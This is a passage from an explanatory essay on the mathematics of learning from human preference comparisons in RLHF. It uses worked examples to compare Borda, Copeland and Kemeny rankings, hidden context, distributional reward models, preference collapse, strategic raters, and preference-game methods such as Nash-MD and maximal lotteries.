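Some developers have several raters judge each pair, then fit the scores to the majority's verdict alone. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems are built this way, and that their developers treat the rest of the information as noise. The Borda theorem still applies, but the win rate within each pair is now 0 or 1. A response's average win rate is then the share of its pairwise contests it wins, which is how Copeland's voting rule ranks candidates.

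Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove this equivalence and recommend the method to developers who collect several judgements per pair. The method's main attraction is that a Condorcet winner always comes first, because it wins all its contests. In the colour example, blue now wins two contests, red one and green none.

The burn replies each win one contest and lose one, so they tie under Copeland's rule and get equal scores. When majority labels form a cycle like this, training multiplies every probability by the same amount, and the policy stays at its reference, as likely to give each reply as it was before training.

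Majority labels also treat a 51% majority the same as a 99% one. In the knee example, they would turn the win rate of 0.8 into 1, and the score gap would grow from 1.39 without limit unless a penalty, such as the one Siththaranjan and colleagues use, kept it finite. A method that protects Condorcet winners can therefore record less about how many people disagreed.

*Differential Voting* offers smooth loss functions meant to imitate Copeland's and Kemeny's voting rules. Its consistency theorem for the Copeland-style loss covers only single pairs, where the logistic loss also follows the majority, so the theorem alone doesn't settle how the Copeland-style loss ranks many responses. Kemeny's rule itself picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual pairwise judgements. For the burn replies, that ranking is A, B, C, which contradicts 35% of raters on A against B, 25% on B against C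 and 60% on A against C, or 1.2 of the average rater's three judgements. The Borda order B, A, C contradicts 1.5 of the three, no better than a ranking chosen at random.

From the same win rates, Borda's rule ranks B first, Kemeny's ranks A first, and Copeland's produces no single winner. Each rule has a reasonable aim, and the raters' answers don't determine which aim the developer should adopt.

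### When the model can't score responses freely

The Borda rule never overturns a unanimous preference. If every rater prefers X to W, then any rater who prefers W to some third response also prefers X to that response. X therefore does at least as well as W against every other response and beats W directly, so X has a higher Borda score.

That guarantee depends on the model being able to score each response independently. In practice, a reward model computes scores from features of the text, using the same parameters for every response, so raising one score changes others. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that under this restriction a fitted reward can rank one response above another that every rater prefers. Their proof covers the linear case, where each response has a list of numerical features, and both the raters' utilities and the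 fitted reward are weighted sums of those features.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose four replies have the following features.

| Reply | Length | Accuracy | Fitted score relative to W |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X | 1 | 2 | −0.15 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Z | 11 | 11 | 1.53 |

Every rater gains half a point of utility from each unit of accuracy. They disagree about length, with 80% gaining a point from each unit and 20% losing a point. W and X are equally long and X is more accurate, so every rater prefers X. On each of the other five pairs, the difference in length determines which reply each rater prefers, so 80% choose the longer one.

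If we fit a reward of the form (weight × length) + (weight × accuracy), using all six pairs equally often, the best weights are about 0.30 for length and −0.15 for accuracy, so the model gives X a lower score than W.

The negative weight on accuracy comes from the comparisons with Z. Y is one unit longer than W and Z is ten units longer, but 80% of raters prefer each of them to W. A reward that used length alone would have to make the score gap between Z and W ten times the gap between Y and W, although the raters split identically. Since Z is also much more accurate, a negative weight on accuracy shrinks the large gap while leaving a moderate gap between Y and W. This improves the fit on several comparisons but worsens it on one where the raters are unanimous.

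Changing the loss function wouldn't help much, because Ge and colleagues' theorem covers essentially every convex loss. Xiao and colleagues report that, with a linear reward, majority labels don't restore unanimity either, though they recover a majority ranking when one exists. Ge and colleagues propose a variant of Copeland's rule that imposes unanimity as an explicit constraint.

Linear rewards are a simplification. They correspond to training only the last layer of a reward model on top of a fixed language model, whereas developers often train the other layers too. According to Halpern and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy extended the failure to richer classes of reward model. Their paper, *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, uses a setting based on methods like Constitutional AI, in which written principles guide the comparisons. The voters are principles such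 as helpfulness and low toxicity, so the failure means that a response can be better on every principle and still receive a lower reward. These results prove that such cases exist, but they don't establish how often trained reward models produce them. The rate could be very low for a large network with plenty of relevant data.

### The case for the Borda order

The Borda order can still be a good one. A response earns a high Borda score by doing reasonably well with many raters against many alternatives, so it is often a compromise that few people strongly oppose. In the colour example, two people in five rank blue last and nobody ranks red last, so someone choosing one colour for a shared room might well pick red. Halpern and colleagues describe the standard objection, which is that Borda also tends to favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

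Whether that is a fault probably depends on the prompt. A compromise makes sense for a question about tone but less sense for the burn replies, where the brevity raters' votes put a curt, partly inaccurate answer above an accurate one. Many of those raters might defer to the accuracy raters if asked.

Raters may also gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda's rule, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Suppose a quarter of the accuracy group, 10% of all raters, falsely claim to prefer C to B. B's win rate over C drops from 0.75 to 0.65 and its Borda score from 0.55 to 0.50, so their favourite, A, wins with 0.525. The tactic is risky, because if the whole accuracy group used it, C, the reply they like least, would win with 0.625.

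*Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* proves that Borda's rule still fails key criteria from social choice theory when a KL penalty holds the policy near its reference. But the same penalty improves the properties of the preference game's equilibrium, which the paper calls the von Neumann winner.

Xiao and colleagues offer the most direct defence. They attribute RLHF's success, despite its failing nearly every majority criterion, to developers usually collecting only one judgement per pair. Each observed win rate is then 0 or 1, just as with majority labels, and fitting the scores again amounts to Copeland's rule. If the labels contain a Condorcet winner, the reward model ranks it first, and if they form a complete ranking, the model recovers that ranking.

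The mathematics is sound, but it guarantees a win only for the winner among the labels, which may not be the winner among the raters. Suppose a separate, randomly chosen person labels each pair of colours. Blue, the majority's favourite, wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Red, the Borda winner, always beats green and beats blue with probability 0.4, so it comes first 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the three labels form a cycle and the scores tie. Blue therefore comes first less often than red, even though the result should protect the majority's favourite. If one person labelled all three pairs, blue would come first 60% of the time, but only because the outcome would be that person's own ranking.

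The theorem also treats each prompt separately, whereas a reward model learns from thousands of prompts at once. Where many prompts are similar, a model that generalises will tend to average their single labels, so the win rates again fall between 0 and 1 and the Borda order returns. A model that fits every label exactly learns the opinion of whoever happened to judge each pair. Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's success on the majority criteria "largely incidental", because it results from the cost of hiring more raters, and they warn that it may not last once developers collect several judgements per pair.

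## When does one score erase a minority or a hidden context?

A minority can lose out without any majority cycle, even when there are only two responses and the fitted scores reproduce every win rate exactly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary assistant that helps high-school students apply to college. The company behind it asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather read something else, so training makes the assistant mention the grant less often. This spares the majority a small annoyance, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

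Suppose 20% of students gain 10 points of utility from hearing about the grant and the other 80% lose 1 point, compared with a reply that leaves it out. The average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so an assistant that maximized average utility would mention the grant. But if each student picks the reply that suits them better, the grant reply wins only 20% of comparisons. Its fitted score is then 1.39 lower than the other reply's, the same gap as in the knee example, so training with a small τ will almost eliminate it.

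The grant reply would still win 20% of comparisons if the poorer students gained 1,000 points, or only 0.1, instead of 10. Average utility favours mentioning the grant whenever their gain exceeds 4, because 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1, but we can't tell from the pooled comparisons whether it does.

### Four sources of hidden context

A student's family income affects which response is better, but the reward model receives only the conversation and the response. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such a variable *hidden context*. In their model, a rater's utility u(y, z) depends on the response y and on the hidden context z, which varies at random from one comparison to the next. The rater picks the response with the higher utility in that context, so the win rate of y over y' is the share of contexts in which y is better, with ties counting as half.

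They describe four ways in which hidden context arises. The rater may know something that the reward model doesn't, such as the day of the week. The developer may have merged data that raters judged by different objectives, say helpfulness in one batch and harmlessness in another. The raters may be different people with different tastes. Or one person may judge inconsistently, which the model represents as a random amount added to each response's utility before the choice. (If those amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, the choices obey the Bradley-Terry formula, as Halpern and colleagues note.)

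Context is hidden when the reward model doesn't receive it. If a student writes in her prompt that her parents can't afford the fees, the model can learn to score the grant reply higher for prompts like hers.

A developer would want to treat these sources differently. If every student mildly disliked the grant reply and the 20% of choices in its favour were mistakes, the developer would be right to leave that reply out. Several papers suggest that the noisy part needs dividing further. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some answers express a stable preference, others a weak one that depends partly on how the task is set up, and others no preference at all. A rater who finds two replies equally good usually has to pick one anyway, and *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies whether disagreement comes from these hidden ties, from lasting differences between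 raters, or from both. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) considers prompts with several acceptable responses, where it is unclear what the pooled preference measures.

### When the score follows average utility

A rater's utility for each response can be written as the population average plus a deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the deviations for different responses are independent draws from the same distribution, then under a mild technical condition the fitted Bradley-Terry scores rank the responses by average utility.

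Suppose y has a higher average than y'. Their deviations follow the same distribution, so y is at least as likely as y' to beat any third response. It also beats y' more than half the time. So y has the higher Borda score and, by the Borda theorem, the higher fitted score.

This condition fits disagreement caused by careless mistakes better than disagreement caused by differences between raters. In the college example, the deviation for the grant reply is +8.8 for a fifth of the students and −2.2 for the rest, while the deviation for the other reply is zero for everyone. Independence is also doubtful when tastes differ, since a rater who likes one short reply more than average probably likes other short replies more too.

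One might hope that the score would at least get the order right whenever the majority on each pair favours the response with the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues have a counterexample, with three groups of raters:

| Response | 60% of raters | 30% of raters | 10% of raters | Average utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.65 |
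| F | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.25 |

D beats both other responses with 60% of the vote, and E beats F with 90%. There is no cycle, and D, the Condorcet winner, has by far the highest average utility. The reward model still ranks E first because E's large win over F outweighs its loss to D, so the ranking doesn't reflect the majority's strong preference for D.

### Why comparisons can't reveal average utility

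Fitting the same data differently won't solve the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations choosing between two responses, y and y'. In the first population, half the raters gain 3 points if they get y' instead of y, and the other half lose 1, so y' is better by 1 point on average. In the second, half gain 1 and half lose 3, so y' is worse by 1 point on average. The win rate is one half in both, so any deterministic method that learns only from comparisons must give both the same ranking, which will be wrong for at least one of them. The same argument applies to the preference game, because its payoffs are these win rates.

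Inconsistent raters can make the problem less severe, because people tend to answer more reliably when they care more. Suppose the students choose by the logistic rule with choice sharpness β = 0.3. The poorer students then pick the grant reply 95% of the time and the richer ones 43% of the time, so the grant reply wins 53% of comparisons overall. At β = 1 it wins only 42%. At low sharpness the logistic function is almost a straight line over the relevant range, so averaging choices is nearly the same as averaging utilities. Halpern and colleagues state the general rule that win rates can't reliably identify the response with the highest average utility unless the function that turns utility differences into choice probabilities is linear. A developer who doesn't know β can't tell how far to trust the win rates.

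Pooled win rates also don't show how many people rank a response first. Suppose one rater ranks three responses E, D, F and another ranks them F, D, E. Every win rate is one half, and neither rater ranks D first. If the rankings were D, E, F and F, E, D, every win rate would still be one half, but one rater would rank D first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that among voting rules that award points by rank, Borda's is essentially the only one that can be computed from win rates. A developer who wanted to give extra weight to first choices, perhaps to protect a devoted minority, would need to know more about each rater's ranking.

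Other kinds of feedback contain some of the missing information. If raters give each response a number, fitting scores by least squares recovers the average rating, but this is useful only if the scale means the same thing to every rater. Halpern and colleagues also point to recent work on how long a rater takes to choose, which can indicate how strong the preference is.

### How Borda compresses strong preferences

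Siththaranjan and colleagues give a formula for what happens to strong preferences. Let F_z(x) be the share of responses whose utility in context z is below x, with ties counting as half. Then

Borda score of y = average over z of F_z(u(y, z)),

where a response's comparison with itself counts as a half. So the Borda score is the response's average percentile in the raters' own rankings, whereas average utility uses u(y, z) itself.

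Suppose a rater's utilities for the possible responses roughly follow a normal distribution. A response of average utility is at the 50th percentile, while responses one, two and three standard deviations above average are at the 84th, 98th and 99.9th. The first standard deviation adds 34 percentage points and the third adds only 2, and percentiles compress strong dislikes in the same way.

This compression hurts the students who need the grant, but it can also protect people. Suppose 1% of users value a reply at 1,000 points and everyone else values it at −5. Its average utility is 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 5 = 5.05, so a system that maximised average utility would give it to everybody, even though it would win only 1% of direct comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Comparing one person's points with another's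 is also a long-standing problem. Percentiles avoid it by confining every rater to the same range, so nobody gains influence by feeling more strongly.

### Two objectives in one dataset

Hidden context can come from the developer's own data, even when no one disagrees about values. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons judged on helpfulness and honesty with others judged on harmlessness. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained separate reward models on the helpfulness data, the harmlessness data, and both together, starting from Meta's language model Llama-2-7B.

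They then scored 187 pairs of replies, each with one safe and one harmful reply, and counted how often the harmful reply scored higher. They also measured how often each reward model agreed with human judgements of helpfulness on a separate test set.

| Training data | Harmful reply scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
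| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on harmlessness was almost always right about the harmful replies, but no better than chance at judging helpfulness. Training on both kinds of data recovered most of the accuracy on helpfulness, but the model now scored the harmful reply higher in 47 pairs instead of 7. Each objective supplied half the labels, so neither is a minority in this dataset. A single score has to trade helpfulness against harmlessness at a rate that nobody deliberately chose.

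The researchers had to create part of the hidden context themselves. The two halves of the original dataset contain noticeably different prompts, and their first reward models learned to infer the objective from the prompt and score the replies accordingly. To prevent this, they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 judged by the same objective as the original human raters, it agreed with them 63% of the time. The experiment therefore measures what happens when the objective is hidden, and a model trained on the original labels might do better.

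### Fitting a distribution instead of a number

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, *distributional preference learning*, gives each response a range of possible scores. In the simpler version, the model outputs an average score m(y) and a spread s(y), and it predicts the win rate as

P(y ≻ y') = Φ((m(y) − m(y')) / √(s(y)² + s(y')²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The categorical version assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores. It predicts the win rate by drawing one score for each response and checking which is higher. (Because the draws are independent, like the three lotteries described earlier, this version can even represent some majority cycles.)

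They first tested the method in a simulation with known true utilities, using responses numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, a response's utility equals its number. From 0.8 upwards, its utility is twice its number in half of the contexts and zero in the other half, so average utility keeps rising with the number. However, the Borda score drops from 0.90 to 0.45 at 0.8. The ordinary reward model closely followed the Borda score, while the distributional model correctly showed a wide spread of utilities from 0.8 upwards.

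The paper uses r² to summarise the spread across a whole dataset. This is the variance of the average scores between responses, divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within each response. A lower value suggests more hidden context. In the simpler version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the mixture. In the categorical version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Only comparisons within one version mean much, because 0.53 is the figure for the mixture in the simpler version and for the harmlessness data alone in the categorical one.

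Taking the spread into account can also make the choice of reply more cautious. Suppose a safe reply has an average score of 0 and a spread of 0.5, while a harmful one has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 1 because the two objectives disagree about it. Ranking by average puts the harmful reply first, but ranking by the 1st percentile puts the safe one first, since the harmful reply's 1st percentile is 0.5 − 2.33 × 1 = −1.83, against −1.16 for the safe reply.

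With this rule, the categorical model scored the harmful reply higher in 13.4% of the test pairs, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary reward model. Its agreement on helpfulness was 66.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's 68.2%. When the same categorical model ranked replies by average score instead, it scored the harmful reply higher in 32.1% of pairs, worse than the ordinary model, so the improvement came from the rule's caution.

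In the college example, the same caution would make matters worse. The grant reply is worth −1 to most students, so its 1st percentile is −1, while the reply that omits the grant stays at 0. Ranking by a low percentile penalises any response that divides people, whether it is harmful or badly needed by a minority. The diagnostic use seems more widely applicable, and Siththaranjan and colleagues encourage developers to examine the responses with a wide spread themselves.

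A single pair of responses can't determine the scale of the fitted average gap and spread. A 20% win rate fits an average gap of −0.84 with a combined spread of 1 just as well as a gap of −8.4 with a combined spread of 10. The impossibility proof for comparison data also applies to the fitted average.

Later work uses several judgements of the same item. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four preference datasets with several annotators per comparison, so the training labels record how the annotators split. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that repeated ratings often cluster or split into opposing camps, which a single normal curve can't represent. Its fitted distributions more often had several peaks on examples where people disagreed more.

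### Preference collapse

Training can make a policy almost always give the reply that only a slim majority of raters prefer. Suppose someone asks for a drink suggestion, and 51% of raters prefer a reply suggesting coffee to one suggesting tea. A policy that maximises the score with no KL penalty will suggest coffee every time, because tea scores slightly lower. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term *preference collapse* for cases where training virtually eliminates what a minority prefers.

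As in the sore knee example, a KL penalty softens this by an amount that depends on τ. A lopsided reference policy causes a different problem. At τ = 1, the trained odds are the reference odds multiplied by the raters' odds. If the reference suggests tea 90% of the time, the trained policy will still suggest it almost 90% of the time, even though most raters prefer coffee. For the college assistant, the reference odds and the raters' odds are both against the minority. If the reference mentions the grant 10% of the time, the trained policy mentions it 2.7% of the time.

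Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of replies from two reference models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that one reply was usually far more probable than the other. They suspect that reply length is the cause, since the probability of an exact reply shrinks with each additional word. Comparing exact replies may exaggerate the bias, because a model can give the same advice often but word it in thousands of ways, so that each long version is very improbable.

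Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus equal to the policy's entropy, which favors varied output. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)), which for two responses reproduces the win rate. Used alone, this bonus made OPT-1.3B produce unnatural text, presumably because it also rewards the many meaningless replies. So they applied it only to replies that the reference policy considers reasonably likely and kept the usual penalty for the others. At τ = 1, this reduced the divergence between the trained policy's choices and the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. Closer agreement with the reward model doesn't correct anything the reward model gets wrong about people.

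A model that matches the win rate can still serve the minority poorly. A poorer student asking the college assistant would hear about the grant only 20% of the time, the same as any other student. For the burn question, matching the fitted scores would mean recommending butter about 27% of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore require matching only for prompts that depend on opinion and have no single correct answer.

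Two years later, Halpern and colleagues still treat collapse as a problem. They cite newer studies in which stronger optimisation amplified majority views and made responses less varied.

### Raters who misreport

Raters who know that their answers influence a model may answer tactically, as some accuracy raters could in the burn example. They gain nothing by doing so when there are only two responses. The poorer students, for example, already give the grant reply all the support they can by answering honestly.

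With three responses, raters can gain by answering falsely. In the earlier example with responses D, E and F, 60% of raters value D at 10, but the reward model ranks E first. If a fifth of those raters, 12% of the total, falsely claim to prefer F to E, then E's win rate over F drops from 0.90 to 0.78. E's Borda score falls to 0.59, just below D's 0.60, so D wins and each of its supporters gains 7 points. They don't risk making F win, because F's score would reach only 0.55 even if all of D's supporters lied. In this case the false answers raise average utility from 2.8 to 6.

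Raters who misreport their preferences can also do serious damage. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that fits a reward to each rater's answers and maximises the estimated average. In the paper's worst case, one rater who strongly disagrees with all the others can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody. A contractor paid by the task may have little reason to try this, but a company or campaign group might if public feedback trained the model.

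*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) cites Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards a dishonest vote. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this result to show that, with k raters, any RLHF method under which honesty is always the best policy can deliver at most 1/k of the best achievable average utility in the worst case. Such a method must either follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two responses.

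Under extra assumptions, medians can limit the incentive to exaggerate. If five people rate a reply 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the median is 5. The person who gave it a 7 can raise the average from 5.4 to 6 by claiming 10 instead, but the median stays at 5. Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this idea by fitting a reward to each rater separately and taking the median of each weight, which makes honesty approximately optimal. But a median also ignores real differences in intensity. The median student loses 1 point from the grant reply, so a rule based on median utility would leave the grant out, however much the poorer students would gain.

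## What does a preference game compute instead?

To take a median across raters, a developer must know which rater gave each answer. The preference game needs only the pooled win rates, the same input as the fitted score. For the burn replies, the score ranks B first, but the game's solution gives B less often than either of the other two replies.

### Solving the burn example

Take the share of raters who prefer one reply and subtract the share who prefer the other. This net margin is 0.30 for A over B, 0.50 for B over C and 0.20 for C over A. Now suppose a policy gives the three replies with probabilities a, b and c. Against an opponent that always gives A, the policy ties when it gives A itself, loses by 0.30 when it gives B and wins by 0.20 when it gives C, so its average margin is 0.20c − 0.30b. An equilibrium policy can't have a negative average against any opponent. In a three-way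 cycle, this means it must break even against each reply:

- against A, 0.20c = 0.30b;
- against B, 0.30a = 0.50c;
- against C, 0.50b = 0.20a.

Since the probabilities add up to one, a = 0.5, b = 0.2 and c = 0.3. This policy wins exactly half the time against any opponent, because every opponent is some mixture of the three replies. A policy that always gave the same reply would lose to one of the others at least 60% of the time.

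Each reply's probability is proportional to the net margin between the other two replies. A gets the largest probability, 0.5, because the margin between B and C is the largest. Pásztor and colleagues write the same solution in terms of group sizes. For this pattern of rankings, a reply's probability is one minus twice the share of raters who rank it second. The accuracy raters, 40% of the pool, rank B second, so B gets 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Under the Borda rule, those second places earn B half a point each, which puts it first.

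The equilibrium also recommends butter 30% of the time. The win rates don't show that C is factually wrong, and a quarter of the raters ranked it first.

A Borda score is also a win rate, but against a fixed opponent that picks each reply as often as it appears in the comparison data. B does best against an opponent that picks every reply equally often. In the game, if a policy favours B, the opponent can respond by picking A more often.

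Munos and colleagues count stability as an advantage of the game. In their three-group example, a tiny change in the group sizes makes the reward method switch from one response to another, while the equilibrium probabilities barely change. The burn example behaves similarly at first. If 3% of all raters leave the brevity group for the accuracy group, A's Borda score rises to 0.555 and B's falls to 0.535, so A gets the highest fitted score. The equilibrium probabilities change only to 0.50, 0.14 and 0.36.

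C's probability went up even though the raters who switched used to rank it second and now rank it last. This is because A now beats B by more, and C's probability depends on that margin. The equilibrium changes smoothly while the cycle lasts, but it can jump when the cycle ends. If the accuracy group keeps growing at the brevity group's expense until it reaches 49.9% of raters, the equilibrium gives A half the time and C 49.8% of the time. At 50.1%, A is a Condorcet winner and the equilibrium always gives A.

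### Maximal lotteries

The minimax theorem guarantees that the game has an equilibrium, which voting theorists had already studied as a way to decide elections by a lottery over the candidates. In a *maximal lottery*, voters comparing its winner with the winner of any other lottery prefer the maximal lottery's winner at least half the time on average, counting ties as half. Halpern and colleagues credit the idea to Germain Kreweras (1965) and its systematic development to Peter Fishburn (1984). They note that the equilibrium policy and the maximal lottery are the same for a single prompt with finitely many responses and no KL penalty. Maura-Rivero and colleagues based *Jackpot!* on this equivalence because it lets people training language models apply results that voting theorists had already proved. If the list of responses is short, linear programming can also find the lottery exactly.

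Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the lottery puts all its probability on one response exactly when that response is a Condorcet winner. If no opponent beats a policy that always gives y, then no response beats y, so y must beat every other response. Conversely, if there is a Condorcet winner, a policy that sometimes gives another response loses to an opponent that always gives the winner. The lottery also can't mix exactly two responses, because one of them beats the other, and an opponent that always gives the stronger one beats the mixture.

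The game therefore always picks blue in the colour example, where the fitted score picks red. In the earlier three-group example, it picks D, the response with the highest average utility, where the score picks E. But it picks coffee every time if 51% of raters prefer coffee to tea, and it never picks a response that mentions the Pell Grant.

Liu and colleagues argue that mixing will be the usual case. They prove that, under impartial culture or the Luce model, the chance of a Condorcet winner among n responses shrinks as n grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√n with three raters and to 1/n with any even number of raters. They present this as good news for minority views. But as with their theorem about cycles, the mixing comes from chance variation in a small panel. With a Luce population's true win rates, the game's solution would always be the response with the greatest weight.

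### Adding the KL penalty

In the penalised game, each player receives its win rate minus τ times its own KL divergence from the reference policy μ. To find the equilibrium, hold the opponent π' fixed for a moment. The win rate P(y ≻ π') is then a single number for each response, so the first player has the same problem as a policy training on a reward score, and the earlier solution applies with the win rate in place of the score. At the equilibrium both players use the same policy, so

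π\*(y) = μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π\*)/τ) / Z.

The policy appears on both sides of the equation because each response's payoff depends on how often the policy gives each of the other responses. Munos and colleagues prove that for every positive τ, exactly one policy satisfies the equation.

If the reference policy gives the three burn replies equally often, the two methods produce these probabilities for A, B and C:

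| τ | Trained on the fitted score | Equilibrium of the game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35%, 38%, 27% | 34%, 34%, 32% |
| 0.1 | 33%, 65%, 2% | 44%, 32%, 24% |
| 0.01 | under 1%, over 99%, under 1% | 51%, 21%, 28% |

As τ shrinks, the first column approaches a policy that always gives B, and the second approaches the lottery.

The same τ is a much heavier penalty in the game, because win rates lie between 0 and 1 while scores are logarithms of odds. For the sore knee, the fitted score gives odds of 4^(1/τ) in favour of the short answer, and the game gives odds of e^(0.3/τ). At τ = 1, the policy trained on the score gives the short answer 80% of the time, and the policy trained with the game gives it 57% of the time. Matching the odds requires a τ about 4.6 times smaller in the game, so a comparison at equal τ can make the game look more tolerant of the minority than it is.

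The two methods can also favour different policies when Bradley-Terry scores reproduce every win rate, if the choice of policy is limited. Munos and colleagues give an example in which y₁, y₂ and y₃ have scores of 0, ln 9 and ln 2, and the policy must give y₁ exactly twice as often as y₂. A policy that gives only those two answers has an average score of (ln 9)/3, or about 0.73, which is higher than the 0.69 from always giving y₃. But raters prefer y₃ to that mixture 50 times out of 99. The average score counts all of y₂'s large lead, whereas a win rate can't go above 1. A strong KL penalty towards a reference policy with the same two-to-one ratio would have a similar effect.

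### Nash-MD, step by step

One natural way to look for the equilibrium is to repeatedly replace the policy with the best reply to it. When the preferences form a cycle and τ is small, this can continue forever without converging. The best reply to a policy that favours A favours C, the best reply to that favours B, and the next favours A again. Older methods for solving games use the average of all the policies visited, which does converge. For a language model, though, that would mean storing and running many copies of a very large network.

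Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD (MD stands for mirror descent) so that the latest policy itself converges. Each step has size η and goes as follows.

1. Blend the current policy π with the reference to make an opponent, whose probability for each response is proportional to π(y)^(1 − ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ).
2. Find each response's win rate against this opponent.
3. Multiply each of the opponent's probabilities by exp(η × that win rate), and rescale. The result is the new policy.

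Their schedule sets η to 2/(τ(t + 2)) at step t, counting from zero. For the burn replies with τ = 0.1 and an even reference policy, the first opponent is the reference policy. B has the best win rate against it, so the policy moves to 37% A, 44% B and 19% C. The second opponent leans towards B, which helps A, and the policy moves to 41% A, 40% B and 19% C. A third step gives 43% A, 38% B and 19% C, closer to the equilibrium in the table. The first step favours B, as the Borda rule does, and the later steps correct for this as the opponent changes.

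After T steps, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). Guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 therefore takes about 80,000 steps at τ = 0.1 and about eight million at τ = 0.01, though convergence may be much faster in practice. The bound gives no guarantee at τ = 0. It also assumes that the algorithm has access to every win rate and can set the probability of each response separately.

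Neither assumption holds for a language model, so the practical version works from samples. It draws one response from the current policy and another from a blend of that policy with the reference, and the preference model estimates the first response's win rate against the second. The update makes the first response more likely if that rate, minus one half and minus the KL penalty, is positive, and less likely if the result is negative. The algorithm samples from the blend by combining the two models' predictions one token (roughly a word or part of one) at a time. This only approximates the blend in the theorem, which mixes the probabilities of complete responses, and Munos and colleagues left the difference for later work.

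### Self-play and later variants

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler opponent, the policy itself. A single policy can play both sides because the two players in a preference game have the same options. The algorithm samples several responses from the current policy, compares them with one another, and rewards each for the share of its comparisons that it wins. This reward is a Borda score that the algorithm keeps recalculating against the current policy. When B becomes more common, A is compared with it more often and A's reward rises.

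Later methods keep the game and change how they solve it.

- *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) fits the policy directly to compared pairs, much as DPO does, but draws new pairs from the policy as it trains. Munos and colleagues describe it as approximating the self-play case of Nash-MD.
- *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) works in rounds, using least squares to fit each new policy to the estimated win rates against the previous one.
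- *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2025) skips the estimation of each response's win rate and minimises a loss on the compared pairs themselves.
- *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2025) aims for the equilibrium without a penalty, which it approaches by updating the reference policy from time to time.
- *Extragradient Preference Optimization* (2025) takes a trial step first, and uses the direction it finds there for the real step. This damps the circling.

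These changes mostly affect compute and convergence. None of them adds information about who the raters are, and each method still depends on the accuracy of its win rates. For 20 responses to a prompt, a reward model must learn 20 scores, while a preference model must learn 190 pairwise win rates.

### Copies and missing comparisons

A preference model has more to learn, but its win rates don't depend on one another. Munos and colleagues point out that, with enough data and a flexible model, the correct estimate for a pair is the same however often the pair appears. A Bradley-Terry score shifts with the mix of comparisons, which is why leaving out one pair could put any burn reply first. But if a preference model wasn't trained on A against C, its estimate of that win rate is a guess, and the equilibrium will depend on it.

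Duplicates matter more for language models than for elections, because a model can word the same advice in hundreds of ways. Suppose the comparison data contain a second copy of burn reply B. A beats both copies, so its Borda score rises from 0.525 to 0.567, while B's falls from 0.55 to 0.533. The fitted score now puts A first, although no rater has changed their mind. The lottery still gives A 50% of the time and C 30%, and the two copies of B share the remaining 20% between them. (With a KL penalty, this stays true if the copies also share B's original probability under the reference policy.)

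Near-copies are harder to handle. Halpern and colleagues report the main results from *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025), whose test is that a new response almost identical to an existing one should get almost the same reward and barely change the rewards of the others. Standard Bradley-Terry fitting fails this test. The proposed fix weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closest to it, so responses in a crowded region count for less. Someone still has to decide how to measure closeness, since two replies about a burn that differ only in the words "butter" and "water" are nearly identical as text but give different advice.

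The lottery can also fail with near-copies, however close they are, according to Halpern and colleagues. In the drink example, if 51% of raters prefer the coffee reply to the tea reply, the lottery always picks coffee. A slightly reworded coffee reply is then added, which 51% of raters prefer to the original, but 51% prefer tea to the reworded version. The three replies form a cycle with equal margins, so the lottery picks each a third of the time, including tea, which it never picked before. The same would happen if each majority were 50.01%.

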